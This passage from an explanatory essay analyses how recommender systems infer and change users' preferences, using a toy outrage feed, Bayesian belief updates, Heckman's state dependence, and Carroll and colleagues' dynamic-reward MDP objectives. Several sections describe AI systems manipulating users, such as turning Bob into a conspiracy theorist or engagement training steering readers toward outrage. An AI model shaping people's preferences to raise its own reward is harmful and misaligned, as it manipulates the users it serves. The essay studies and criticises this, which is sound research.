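Published systems often mix the placements. *GraphRAG-IRL* (2026) learns a reward function from the sequence of items that each user rated positively, but its state also summarises the user's preference distributions. If the user's taste shifts, the state changes and the reward function can stay the same. *MTRec* (2025) uses a "mental reward" that represents how the user really values an item. It models this reward as random because both unpredictable environmental factors and preference shifts could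 influence it, so changes in e and θ go into the same noise. According to *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025), users' interests help define an environment that "exists independently of any single recommender". This description is convenient for the paper's supervised training on logged data, but a reader who took it literally might conclude that a recommender can't change its users' interests.

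### What could justify the labels

A defender of factored models can reply that the relabelling argument leaves out what the labels mean. In a causal model, calling state 1 a changed taste rather than a changed catalogue implies that the change would stay with the reader if someone replaced the catalogue.

The reply is correct, as we can see by adding an action that restores the original catalogue and taking it in state 1. If the state represents the reader's taste, the action leaves it unchanged, and she still clicks on outrage with probability 0.6. If the state represents the catalogue, the action returns the system to state 0, where she clicks on outrage with probability 0.1 and on ordinary stories with probability 0.4. The two models now give different click probabilities after the same action, so matching their states no longer makes them equivalent. The relabelling works only when the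 model is limited to the recommender's ordinary actions.

A causally factored model therefore represents the distinction through its predictions about actions the recommender may never take. Its labels can be wrong, and a log of one reader's clicks on the usual feed may not be enough to check them.

The most direct way to tell a change in taste from a change in the catalogue is a same-menu test with a comparison group. A site could show outrage stories to a random half of its readers and ordinary stories to the rest, then offer both groups the same outrage titles. If the stories change taste as in the example, the exposed readers will click with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.1. If only the catalogue has changed, both groups will click at the same rate, high for the new titles and low for the old ones. If the feed chose the titles instead, it might find better outrage titles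 only for readers who had already seen some, which would look like a change in taste.

In the model of Lin and colleagues, a creator's relevance to a user depends only on the angle between their vectors. Turning one user by 30 degrees has the same effect on her recommendations as turning every creator by 30 degrees the other way, so data about her alone can't distinguish the two. Data about a second user whose vector hasn't moved can distinguish them, because the creators' relevance to that user changes if the creators turned but not if only the first user did.

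Many papers choose the labels by assumption. *Fairness Begins with State* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a user's true preferences have a simple hidden structure, and that exposure and popularity distort the record of her behaviour. The system then tries to recover her preferences unaffected by exposure. That makes sense if popular items get clicks from people who don't much like them. But if exposure gave a user a real taste for those items, the same method would try to remove that taste as noise. Kasirzadeh and Evans draw an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later interests, which they say represents a possible dependence whose mechanism they do not model.

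Success in deployment is also weak evidence for the labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that YouTube's 2019 system was based on the premise that recommendations shape users' later states. One correction to the training method nearly tripled the nominations of videos from outside the historically top ranks, and another raised watch time by 0.85%. But the engineers did not isolate the effect of recommendations on later user states, so the gains could have come from showing people a wider and better selection.

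Some labels imply claims that no experiment on clicks could check. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, and Diana, whom an AI trainer can nudge off the couch. Before the change, both rate the system's influence at −100 and being left alone at 10. Afterwards, they rate them at 100 and −100. The two DR-MDPs are mathematically identical, and in each θ stands for the person's own evaluations. Most people would still want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. These judgments depend on the descriptions "conspiracy theorist" and "energized", which are not part of the mathematics.

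## Partially observable models: learning a preference or changing it

In the two-state outrage feed, the recommender observes its reader's state directly. A real recommender has to infer her preferences from her clicks, and a story that reveals what she likes may also change it. A model with hidden states can separate these two effects on average, though rarely for a single reader.

### Same clicks, different reasons

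Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students: Alice, who cares about politics, and Bob, who had been clicking on student articles for the photos of his friends. Suppose the feed shows both of them an article on federal politics, and both click. Bob may already have had an interest in politics that his earlier clicks did not reveal, or the student articles may have given him one, but the platform's record is the same in either case.

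Kasirzadeh and Evans don't assume that their hidden variable for a user's interests is Markov, so its next value may depend on many earlier ones. They also doubt that any practical redesign of the recorded state could easily remove this variable's influence. An MDP whose whole state is a table of clicks therefore uses observations of a partially observable process as if they were the full state.

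*Partially Observable Markov Decision Process for Recommender Systems* (2016) argues against using a user's actions as states because no system observes what she would do with every item. It is better to treat her actions as evidence that depends, with some probability, on a hidden state. In an example from *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), each horror film moves a viewer one way along a line of hidden states and each comedy moves her the other way, but the system records only whether she watched. One viewing is weak evidence of where she is. The whole sequence of recommendations and responses is better evidence because it also includes what has moved her.

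### Updating a belief

Suppose a fifth of the readers like outrage stories and click on them with probability 0.6, while the rest click with probability 0.1. The recommender's belief that a new reader likes outrage starts at 0.2. It shows her an outrage story, and if her tastes are fixed, Bayes' rule gives the belief after a click as

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.12}{0.20} = 0.6$$

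If she doesn't click, the belief falls to 0.08/0.80 = 0.1. A fifth of new readers click, so the average belief afterwards is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, the same as before.

Now suppose that seeing the story, whether or not the reader clicks, also leads half of the readers who didn't like outrage to start liking it. After a click, there is a 0.4 chance that the reader didn't like outrage when she clicked. Half of that probability shifts to liking it, so the belief that she now likes outrage becomes 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. After no click, it becomes 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55.

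| Response to the first story | Share of readers | Belief if tastes are fixed | Belief if exposure converts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| No click | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Average | | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The general version follows from the update rule. Let b(θ) be the belief before action a, let o be the observation, and let preferences change after the response. Then

$$b'_o(\theta') = \frac{\sum_\theta b(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta' \mid \theta, a)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

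To average over observations, multiply each b′ by the probability of its observation and add. The denominators cancel, and for each θ the probabilities of the observations sum to 1, which leaves

$$\sum_o P(o \mid b, a)\, b'_o(\theta') = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, P(\theta' \mid \theta, a)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the observation. If preferences are fixed, it equals b(θ′), so learning makes beliefs about different readers diverge without changing their average. If preferences change, the average changes with them, because in a correct model the average belief equals the true share of readers with each preference.

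We can therefore test for induced preference change by subtracting the average belief under the reference policy from the average belief under the deployed policy at the same later time. Any difference is influence, because what each policy has learned averages out under that policy. For example, if the share of users who like outrage would have risen from 0.20 to 0.25 because of a scandal in the news, without any outrage on the feed, but rises to 0.60 under the deployed policy, the policy accounts for 35 percentage points of the rise.

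The average must be taken over beliefs. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, uses the same property, which economists call Bayes plausibility, to study a system that sees only a noisy signal of each person's fixed type and then shows her what she probably prefers. He proves that if a minority makes up a share α of the population, the share of people who receive minority content can be anything from zero to 2α, depending on the noise. On the outrage feed, such a system would show outrage to nobody at first, because its initial belief that a reader prefers outrage is 0.2, which is below one half. After one click or non-click from each reader, it would show outrage to a fifth of them. A signal that set the system's belief to exactly 0.5 for 40% of readers and to zero for the rest could raise the share to 40%, if the system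 settles ties in favour of outrage. The share of readers shown outrage can therefore rise without any change in their tastes.

The test can also miss influence when changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the stories make half of the readers who like outrage stop liking it and make an eighth of the others start, a tenth of all readers move each way and the average stays at 0.2. A description of θ with separate averages for readers who started with different preferences would reveal these changes.

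A more serious weakness is that someone has to supply the model. After one story, before anyone has responded to a second, a designer who builds conversion into the update will compute an average belief of 0.6, while one who assumes fixed tastes will compute 0.2. They can learn which of them is right only from later clicks.

### Why past clicks predict later ones

Readers who clicked on one outrage story can be likelier to click on the next even if the first story converted no one. With fixed tastes, a reader who clicked on the first story clicks on the second with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40, compared with 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15 for a reader who didn't. The probabilities differ because the first group contains a larger share of readers who already favored outrage stories.

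| | Tastes fixed | Exposure converts |
|---|---|---|
| Second click, after a click | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Second click, after no click | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Second click, all readers | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The overall rate is a better guide to whether tastes have changed than the gap between the two groups. The rate stays at 0.20 with fixed tastes and doubles under conversion. The gap is wider with fixed tastes (0.25) than under conversion (0.125), because conversion makes the readers who didn't click more like those who did.

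Economists have met the same problem in studying unemployment. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again, either because unemployment damages their prospects or because some people were always at greater risk. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, called the first "true state dependence" and the second "spurious state dependence". He illustrated them with people drawing balls from urns, where a red ball means that an event such as unemployment happens. In one scheme, each person has an urn with a different mixture and puts the ball back after every draw. A person's past draws help to predict the next one only because they reveal what is in the urn. In another, everyone starts with the same mixture, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls to the urn, so the draw itself makes red more likely next time.

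The first of these is the outrage feed with fixed tastes. The second differs slightly from the feed with conversion, in which the change comes from seeing the story, not from clicking on it. Measuring the effect of exposure requires comparing readers who saw the story with readers who did not, since comparing those who clicked with those who didn't would miss an effect that both groups share.

Heckman drew on earlier work on accident-proneness to argue that counts taken across a population cannot separate the two explanations, and that the analyst needs a history for each person. For woman i in period t, let d be 1 if she works and 0 if not. A simple version of his model is

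$$d(i,t) = \phi(i) + \delta \sum_{t' < t} d(i,t') + U(i,t)$$

Here φ(i) is a woman's underlying tendency to work, δ is the effect of each earlier period of work, and U is chance. An analyst who assumes everyone has the same φ will overestimate δ, because women with a high φ have worked more in the past and are more likely to be working now. On the outrage feed with fixed tastes, regressing the second click on the first gives a slope of 0.25 across all readers, but zero among readers who share the same taste.

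In Heckman's data on married women, past work still predicted current work for those beyond their childbearing years after he allowed for very general differences between women, but the effect was weak for younger women. Methods that controlled poorly for those differences greatly overstated the effect of past work. He also found that the unmeasured differences faded over time. This matches another of his urn schemes, in which someone keeps swapping some of the balls at random, regardless of what the person draws. On a feed, the equivalent is tastes that drift for reasons unrelated to the recommendations. A reader whose click rate rises over two years might be drifting in this way, so even a long history of one person needs to be compared with behavior under a reference policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans think that telling natural shifts from induced ones requires a better understanding of why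 preferences shift.

Even true state dependence need not be a change in preference. Heckman's definition covers any effect of experience on "preferences, prices, or constraints", so it would include the boxing reader who has only learned how judges score a fight.

### Probing and steering

A recommender that plans ahead has a reason to show stories it expects to do badly, because the response helps it choose what to show next. Control engineers have studied this since the 1960s. According to *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Feldbaum coined the term "dual control" in 1960–61 for controllers that account for what they will learn from future observations as well as what they have learned from past ones. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) equates his division of effort between estimating and controlling a system with what is now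 called the exploration–exploitation trade-off. Estimation and control can interfere with each other. In *Caution and probing in stochastic control*, Jacobs and Patchell (1972) concluded that outside a well-behaved class of problems, the control rule may need extra terms for "caution", which holds back an action because of uncertainty, and "probing", which acts to reduce that uncertainty.

The outrage feed shows how different the two motives are. As in the earlier example, readers who like outrage click on ordinary stories with probability 0.2, and other readers do so with probability 0.4. For a new reader, an ordinary story earns 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.36 expected clicks and an outrage story earns 0.20. Outrage is the better choice only when the belief that she likes it exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43.

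With fixed tastes, a policy can show an outrage story for one round and then stick to whichever kind of story looks better. If the reader clicks, it continues with outrage and averages 0.40 clicks a round. If not, it returns to ordinary stories and averages 0.38. Overall, it averages 0.384 clicks in each later round, only 0.024 more than if it had not tried the outrage story. If each exposure instead converts half of the remaining readers to a taste for outrage, a policy that always shows outrage gets an average of 0.20 clicks in the first round, then 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55, approaching 0.60.

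| Rounds | Ordinary throughout | One outrage story, then the better kind (tastes fixed) | Outrage throughout (exposure converts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 2.88 | 2.89 | 4.00 |

The first outrage story takes eight rounds to make up for its initial loss if it only reveals the reader's preference, but three if it converts her. The probing policy stops showing outrage if she ignores the first story. When exposure converts, the recommender's belief is above 3/7 whether she clicks or not, so it shows outrage next and gains nothing from observing her response.

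*Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) deals with a related case in control theory. A controller can sometimes act optimally by treating its current estimate as exact, even though its actions produce information. One sufficient condition is that the expected future cost doesn't depend on that information. The theorem covers a particular class of linear systems and would not carry over directly to a feed, but it is useful to ask there too whether the information affects future cost. If a designer's model would recommend the same sequence of stories whatever the reader did, those recommendations can't be justified by what they reveal about the reader.

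Textbook dual control usually assumes that the unknown parameter stays fixed while the controller changes something else. For example, an engineer can learn a load's weight by lifting it, which doesn't change the weight. On a feed, the unknown parameter θ is itself what changes. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), the match between a person and an item both predicts her rating of the item and determines how it changes her preferences, so a system cannot measure her preferences without changing them. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* at least offers a notation for this, combining the states and the unknown parameters into one augmented state that also allows for parameters that change.

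### A model of listeners who react

Meshram, Gopalan and Manjunath (2016), in *Optimal Recommendation to Users that React*, built one of the earlier recommendation POMDPs in which showing an item changes the user's response to it. For each item, such as a song, the listener has a hidden interest that is either high or low. Playing the song always leaves her interest low. In each round without it, a low interest becomes high with probability q. If the system plays the song when her interest is high, she responds well for certain, and if her interest is low she does so with probability ρ. After k rounds of waiting, the chance of a good response is

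$$f(k) = 1 - (1-\rho)(1-q)^k$$

The best policy is to wait until the belief that her interest is low falls to a threshold, play the song, and start waiting again. If the system waits k rounds before each play and earns λ from something else in each of those rounds, its average reward per round is (λk + f(k))/(k + 1), where f(k) is the expected reward from playing the song after the wait. With q = 0.5, ρ = 0.1 and λ = 0.4, waiting one round gives 0.475, two rounds 0.525 and three rounds 0.522, so the system should wait two rounds.

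In this model, the system changes the listener's interest but learns about other variables. Playing the song resets her interest however she responds, so her response gives the system no information about her interest in the next round. It is informative only about q and ρ, which stay fixed. Meshram and colleagues estimate these with Thompson sampling, in which the system draws a pair of values at random from its current belief, follows the best policy for that pair through one cycle, and updates the belief with the response. Learning and changing are separate here because the model assumes that a recommendation's effect is certain. The change in interest is also closer to fatigue with a song than to a lasting change of taste. *Monte Carlo Rollout Policy for Recommendation Systems with Dynamic User Behavior* (2021) extends this kind of model to four levels of interest, and the system holds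 a belief over them for each item.

The random draws balance risk and reward, and they also help the system distinguish between listeners by varying the wait. Suppose the system always waited two rounds and saw good responses 77.5% of the time. That rate would fit a listener with q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, but also one who recovers more slowly and is more tolerant when bored, with q ≈ 0.39 and ρ = 0.4. The system could not distinguish them with more data from the same policy. It could do so by waiting one round, since the first listener would respond well 55% of the time and the second 63%.

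### What logged data confound

This problem is worse in an ordinary log, because the policy that produced it used people's past clicks to decide what to show them. If readers' tastes are fixed and the outrage feed shows a second outrage story only to those who clicked on the first, and a third only to those who clicked on both, the click rate in the log rises from 0.20 to 0.40 and then to 0.55. If the feed had instead shown all three stories to everyone, and each story had given a taste for outrage to half of the readers who still lacked it, the rates would have been 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50. An analyst who looked only at click rates could easily mistake the first log for a record of people acquiring a taste.

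This kind of selection is large in practice. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues fitted a choice model to viewing data from two million Netflix users. They compared the chance that a typical targeted user watches a recommended title with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. They estimate that 51.3% of the difference reflects what the targeted users were already inclined to watch. Another 6.8% is the effect of a recommendation on an average user, and the rest comes from recommending titles to users who respond more strongly to the recommendation.

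To get these figures, Zielnicki and colleagues treat recommendations as if they were random among users with the same recorded features and history. Unrecorded differences between users like Alice and Bob don't violate this assumption by themselves, since a system that has the same record for both can't deliberately treat them differently. The assumption fails if the system used information that the model leaves out. As a check, they randomly raised or lowered the share of recommendations from different categories in an experiment, and compared the resulting shifts in viewing between titles with the model's predictions. The correlation was 0.86, which supports the model's account of substitution between titles, but the experiment doesn't test whether watching one title changes the taste for another. They cite Heckman's problem and say that they are more interested in modelling how tastes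 evolve than in separating his two explanations.

Other recent work infers preference change directly from the log. *MEMOIR* (2026) measures "preference drift" in Amazon reviews by how much the mix of categories changes from one period to the next, how much a user's average rating varies, and what fraction of items is new to her. It concludes that preference evolution is a dominant pattern. But a person with constant tastes would also score above zero on these measures. If she buys four things in each period, and each is equally likely to come from either of two categories, the mix will differ between consecutive periods 73% of the time by chance alone. Someone with a constant love of detective novels will keep buying ones she hasn't read, which count as new items. The measures may still help to predict purchases, which is the system's purpose.

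The opposite assumption, that preferences are fixed, is just as common. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) estimates a viewer's preference for a genre from how often she has chosen it before, and leaves evolving preferences to future work. Under this model, a viewer who chose comedies 82 times out of 99 has a strong preference for comedy. She may have had that preference all along, but the same count would also fit a viewer who came to like comedy because of the first ten she watched.

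Retraining makes it harder to distinguish learning a preference from changing it, since each new model learns from behaviour that the last one shaped. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) cites work by Chaney and colleagues on how repeated training on such data may reduce diversity and long-run usefulness.

### When the choice model is wrong

All of these inferences depend on a choice model, the assumed link between what a person prefers and what she clicks on. A mistake in the choice model can look exactly like a change in preference.

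Suppose everyone sees two outrage stories, the first low on the page and the second at the top. Readers who like outrage find such stories wherever they are and click each with probability 0.6. Other readers click the first with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.35, because of its position. Nobody's taste changes. The probability of clicking the second story is 0.50 for readers who clicked the first, 0.375 for those who didn't, and 0.40 overall. These are exactly the probabilities in the conversion case. A designer whose choice model ignores position will conclude that 40% of readers have acquired a taste for outrage.

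Better prediction won't reveal this mistake, because both models predict the two rounds perfectly. Carroll and colleagues' method for estimating preferences assumes that the form of the choice model is known. In simulation, they found that poor predictions of choices were a good sign that the assumed form was wrong, but this check can't separate models that make the same predictions. More variation would help separate them. If the site puts a third outrage story at the top, the overall click rate will rise to 0.50 if conversion was the cause and stay at 0.40 if position was.

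### What randomised exposure adds

Randomly assigning who sees the first outrage story in the same-menu test removes the selection found in logs. Both groups later see the same test story. If tastes are fixed, the click rate should be 0.20 in each group. If exposure converts readers, it should be 0.40 among the exposed readers and 0.20 among the rest. Putting the test story at the top of the page for both groups would change the rates, but it could not create a difference between the groups if tastes were fixed.

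Inferring preferences from clicks still requires the choice model. Dividing the 0.20 difference in click rates by the 0.50 difference between readers who like outrage and readers who don't gives 0.40, the share of all readers whom the story converted. If liking outrage raised the chance of a click by only 0.25, the same experiment would imply a share of 0.80. Randomisation establishes that the story had an effect, but the estimated size of the change in θ depends on the assumed choice model.

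The site also has to stop the recommender from adapting between the first story and the test. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report an experiment in which a short-video platform showed a random group of users celebrity videos telling people to go to sleep, and those users then used the app more for weeks. They attribute the lasting rise to the recommender, which had rarely shown these users celebrity content and so had little data showing that they liked it until the campaign supplied some. The random assignment shows that the campaign caused the increase, but Luo and colleagues need other evidence, such as how the feed's mix of content changed afterwards, to tell whether these users already liked celebrities or had only just come to like them.

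Random exposure can change preferences, as it does in Lin and colleagues' model of users and creators. In the mathematical model of *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), a recommender that shows every item equally often brings a user's preferences to the same point wherever they began. One that only repeats its best guess makes the user come to prefer the repeated item to all others. The first policy produces much better data, but collecting that data still affects users.

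Even if we know the averages exactly, we can't be sure about an individual reader. Suppose exposure to an outrage story converts half of the readers who don't yet like outrage, and one reader ignores the first such story but clicks on the second. There is a 16% chance that she liked outrage all along and happened to skip the first story, and a 12% chance that she still doesn't like it and clicked anyway. That leaves a 72% chance that the first story converted her, and her two responses alone don't justify a higher estimate.

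## Whose preferences should score the outcome

An experiment could show exactly how outrage stories change a reader's taste without showing whether the change was good for her. She would rate the same stories differently before and after the change, so any score for the feed depends on whether the scorer uses her earlier or later preferences.

In the two-state example, one outrage story moves the reader permanently from state 0 to state 1. Over ten rounds, showing only ordinary stories yields 4.0 expected clicks, and showing only outrage stories yields 5.5. Suppose that a story is worth as much to her as her chance of clicking on it, and that state 1 represents a changed taste. The total of 5.5 then counts each story at its value to her when she saw it. By the preferences she started with, the ten outrage stories are worth 0.1 each, or 1.0 in total. By the preferences she ends with, they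 are worth 0.6 each, or 6.0 in total. Ordinary stories never change her preferences, so they score 4.0 by either set of preferences.

| Score over ten rounds | Ordinary throughout | Outrage throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Taste reading, preferences at the time | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Taste reading, initial preferences | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Taste reading, final preferences | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Catalogue reading, any of these | 4.0 | 5.5 |

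If state 1 represents a changed catalogue instead, her preferences are the same in every round. The later outrage stories are worth 0.6 to her because they are better stories, and showing outrage throughout scores 5.5 whichever round's preferences we use. Other readers may miss the good ordinary writers, but the feed did not serve her badly by her earlier preferences. Whether state 1 represents a change in her preferences or in her environment does not affect which policy earns the most clicks, but it does affect how we judge that policy. Its score by her initial preferences is 1.0 if her preferences changed and 5.5 if the catalogue did.

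### When no policy is best for every θ

The dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues makes this choice of preferences explicit. Its transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state s′ and the person's next preferences θ′. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which assigns a reward to every transition, including those that occur when the person has different preferences. The model can therefore represent how a reader who dislikes outrage now would rate the outrage stories she will enjoy next month.

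A policy is optimal with respect to a particular θ if it maximises the total reward when R_θ scores every step:

$$\pi_\theta^* \in \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every reachable θ. A θ is reachable if some policy gives it a positive probability. On the taste reading, the outrage feed is ambiguous. Scored by θ₀, the best policy is to show ordinary stories throughout, which scores 4.0. Scored by θ₁, the best policy is to show outrage throughout, which scores 6.0, while showing ordinary stories throughout scores 2.0. On the catalogue reading, the feed is not ambiguous because only θ₀ is reachable.

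To judge an ambiguous case, someone has to choose a utility function U(ξ), which scores a whole trajectory ξ of states, preferences and actions. This choice determines whose preferences count.

### The conspiracy theorist and the reluctant poet

The choice of whose preferences to use matters in the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. In each round the system can expose him to conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer in the next round, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state he rates exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10, but as a believer he rates exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100.

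If we score each round by Bob's preferences at the time, exposing him ten times earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, while leaving him alone earns 100. Converting him is the better plan when the horizon is three rounds or longer. If we score every round by his final preferences, converting him is better even over a single round, because as a believer he rates his own conversion at 100.

Scoring outcomes by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts in his natural state. If he is already a believer when the designer measures his preferences, the best policy by that score is to keep exposing him. If he recovered by chance, the policy would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Measuring his preferences again later may not help, because a believer would ask for the exposure to continue.

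A second example is adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He never pursues it on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life and rates each round of it at −10. Scored by his initial preferences, the best policy is to make Derek a poet and keep him one. Scoring by initial preferences can therefore still reward the system for changing them, because the way to fulfil Derek's ambition is to turn him into someone who no longer has it.

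If each round is scored by Derek's preferences at the time, the assistant does not try to influence him, which Carroll and colleagues consider the better result. This judgment is easier to dispute than the one about Bob. Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, so one could argue that influencing him would give him what he asked for.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a person whose preferences change. "Inaction" below is their do-nothing reference policy.

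| Objective | What the score is | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Sum over all steps, each rated by the preferences held at that step | The person living through a moment should judge it | Can favour changing people into ones who give higher ratings |
| Final reward | Sum over all steps, each rated by the preferences held at the end | People judge better in retrospect | Ignores every earlier objection to the change |
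| Initial reward | Sum over all steps, each rated by the preferences held at the start | Later preferences don't count, so there should be no gain from changing them | Lock-in, or a life the person comes to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | Sum over all steps, each rated by the preferences likely at that step under inaction | People develop without the system, so the standard should too | Gives up on improving on that development, and can still change people |
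| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies under which preferences evolve as they do under inaction | Rules out influence, then serves current preferences | Rules out good influence too, and may leave only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current step alone, rated by current preferences | A system that ignores the future can't gain by shaping it | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
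| Privileged reward | Sum over all steps, each rated by one chosen θ* | Some preferences may be the right ones | Someone has to choose θ*, and the policy may still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | No sum: a policy at least as good as inaction by every θ, and not improvable for one θ without loss to another | Changes people only where all their possible preferences approve | Often leaves only inaction |

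Suppose that, in the outrage feed, state 1 is a changed taste and inaction means showing ordinary stories. The objectives then favour different policies. Real-time reward and final reward favour outrage throughout, while the policy that privileged reward favours depends on the chosen θ*. The other five objectives favour ordinary stories for a reader who starts in state 0.

The natural shifts result depends heavily on the reference policy. Let p be the probability that the reader would by now have come to like outrage under the reference policy. An ordinary story then scores 0.4 − 0.2p and an outrage story scores 0.1 + 0.5p, so the outrage story is better once p exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. Suppose that under the reference policy she browses the web, with a 2% chance each day of acquiring the taste. Then p passes 3/7 after 28 days. The best policy shows her outrage stories from the 29th day,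 although she still dislikes them, because she would have had a 43% chance of liking them by then under the reference policy.

ParetoUD combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability", which requires a policy to score at least as high as inaction under every reachable θ. It works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The would-be cook and the would-be teacher disagree about which career is better, but both think staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either one. Where preferences conflict more sharply, the requirement favors the default, whatever it is. If inaction on the outrage feed meant an even mix of the two kinds of story, it would score 2.5 under θ₀ and 4.0 under θ₁. Only an even mix would pass, because more outrage would lower the score under θ₀ and less would lower it under θ₁.

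Carroll and colleagues work out the best policy under each objective in five invented examples and mark the results as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, noting that readers may disagree. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD receive no "undesirable" mark, and the best policy under them is nearly always inaction. Real-time reward, which the paper criticises most, receives one such mark, in Bob's example. Natural shifts reward receives two. Five invented examples are enough to prove that each objective can fail, which is how the paper uses them, but not to estimate how often each would fail on a real feed.

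### Why engagement training resembles real-time reward

A recommender trained with reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, and nothing in its formula mentions θ. In practice each reward is a click or some minutes of viewing, which the user supplies at the time with the preferences she then has. The reward at step t is therefore R_θₜ, and the sum is

$$U_{RT}(\xi) = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \cdots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

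Training a recommender on users' live clicks uses real-time reward, which scores each outcome by the preferences the user has at that moment, though the designers may never have considered the alternatives. The same is true of training on logs, or on simulated users fitted to logs, because logged clicks also reflect the preferences users had when they clicked.

The match is approximate. Carroll and colleagues assume that the recorded history is rich enough to reveal each user's θ, that preferences change by the same rules in everyone, and that the training data cover the users the system will meet. When the recorded history can't distinguish two users with different preferences, the system learns a blend of their rewards that may match nobody's. The argument also depends on treating engagement as the user's own evaluation. A reader who clicks on stories she considers a waste of time gives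 the system a high reward, but she would not rate those rounds highly even at the time.

Systems that rank one item at a time can end up with the same objective. Some predict a long-run measure, such as total watch time in the session, show the item with the highest prediction, and retrain on the results. Carroll and colleagues point out that repeating this cycle amounts to policy iteration, a standard method for solving an MDP, in which retraining evaluates the latest policy and re-ranking improves on it.

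The outrage feed shows how the cycle could work over ten rounds. Suppose the site first shows everyone ordinary stories, apart from a few random trials. In the first batch of data, an outrage story followed by nine ordinary ones yields 0.1 + 9 × 0.2 = 1.9 clicks, compared with 4.0 from ten ordinary stories, so the system avoids outrage for new readers. But readers who have already seen an outrage story click more on outrage, so the retrained system gives them more of it. In the next batch, a first outrage story yields 0.1 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.5 clicks, because the system now follows it with others. After the second retraining, new readers get outrage from the start, even though the system never plans beyond the item it is ranking.

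A recommender system's ability to influence its users depends on accurate predictions and a stable environment, and real platforms also filter and reorder their results to add variety. According to Carroll and colleagues, nobody has yet studied how far such complications reduce this ability.

### Putting the preference in the state

Someone used to ordinary MDPs may object that a family of reward functions is unnecessary. The modeller can put θ in the state, as in a factored MDP, and use one reward function that depends on it. The problem then has a best policy in the usual sense, and the ambiguity disappears.

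The modeller still has to choose that reward function. When the first outrage story moves the reader from (e₀, θ₀) to (e₀, θ₁), the reward is 0.1 by her preferences before the story and 0.6 by her preferences after it. Each later outrage story earns 0.6 either way, so outrage throughout totals 5.5 under the first rule and 6.0 under the second. If her initial preferences, θ₀, are used to score every story, each earns 0.1 and the total is 1.0. All three choices give ordinary MDPs, provided that in the last one the state also records her initial preferences.

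Carroll and colleagues reply that the objection that an ordinary MDP is enough has two possible meanings. It may mean that the θ in the current state should score the current step, which is real-time reward and needs a defence. Or it may leave open which θ should score the step, in which case the original question remains unanswered. The objector is right that an ordinary MDP is always enough, but only after someone has chosen U. The DR-MDP's notation makes the alternatives easy to see, though it doesn't improve predictions.

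A further problem with the first meaning is that real-time reward can give a higher score to a change that every version of the person opposes. Suppose a person in her usual state rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she rates them at 25 and 20, so she prefers being left alone in both states. Over ten rounds, leaving her alone totals 50, but influencing her in the first nine rounds and stopping in the tenth totals 185, because she rates both options higher once influenced.

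A defender of real-time reward could reply that if the numbers measure happiness, a person who enjoys everything more is better off, whatever she says about the method. This holds only if 25 in one state means more happiness than 5 in the other. Reward-learning methods don't establish that, because they infer each number from comparisons or ratings made in a single state. Asking for more careful numbers may not help either. If Bob in his natural state knew how the scores would be used, he could rate exposure far below −100 to outweigh all the later rounds. The believer could raise his own ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

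### What the formal structure leaves out

Suppose it is right to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, the woman on the couch, whose DR-MDP is identical to his. Any rule based only on the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even where a uniquely right behaviour exists, the structure of the model may not be enough to identify it.

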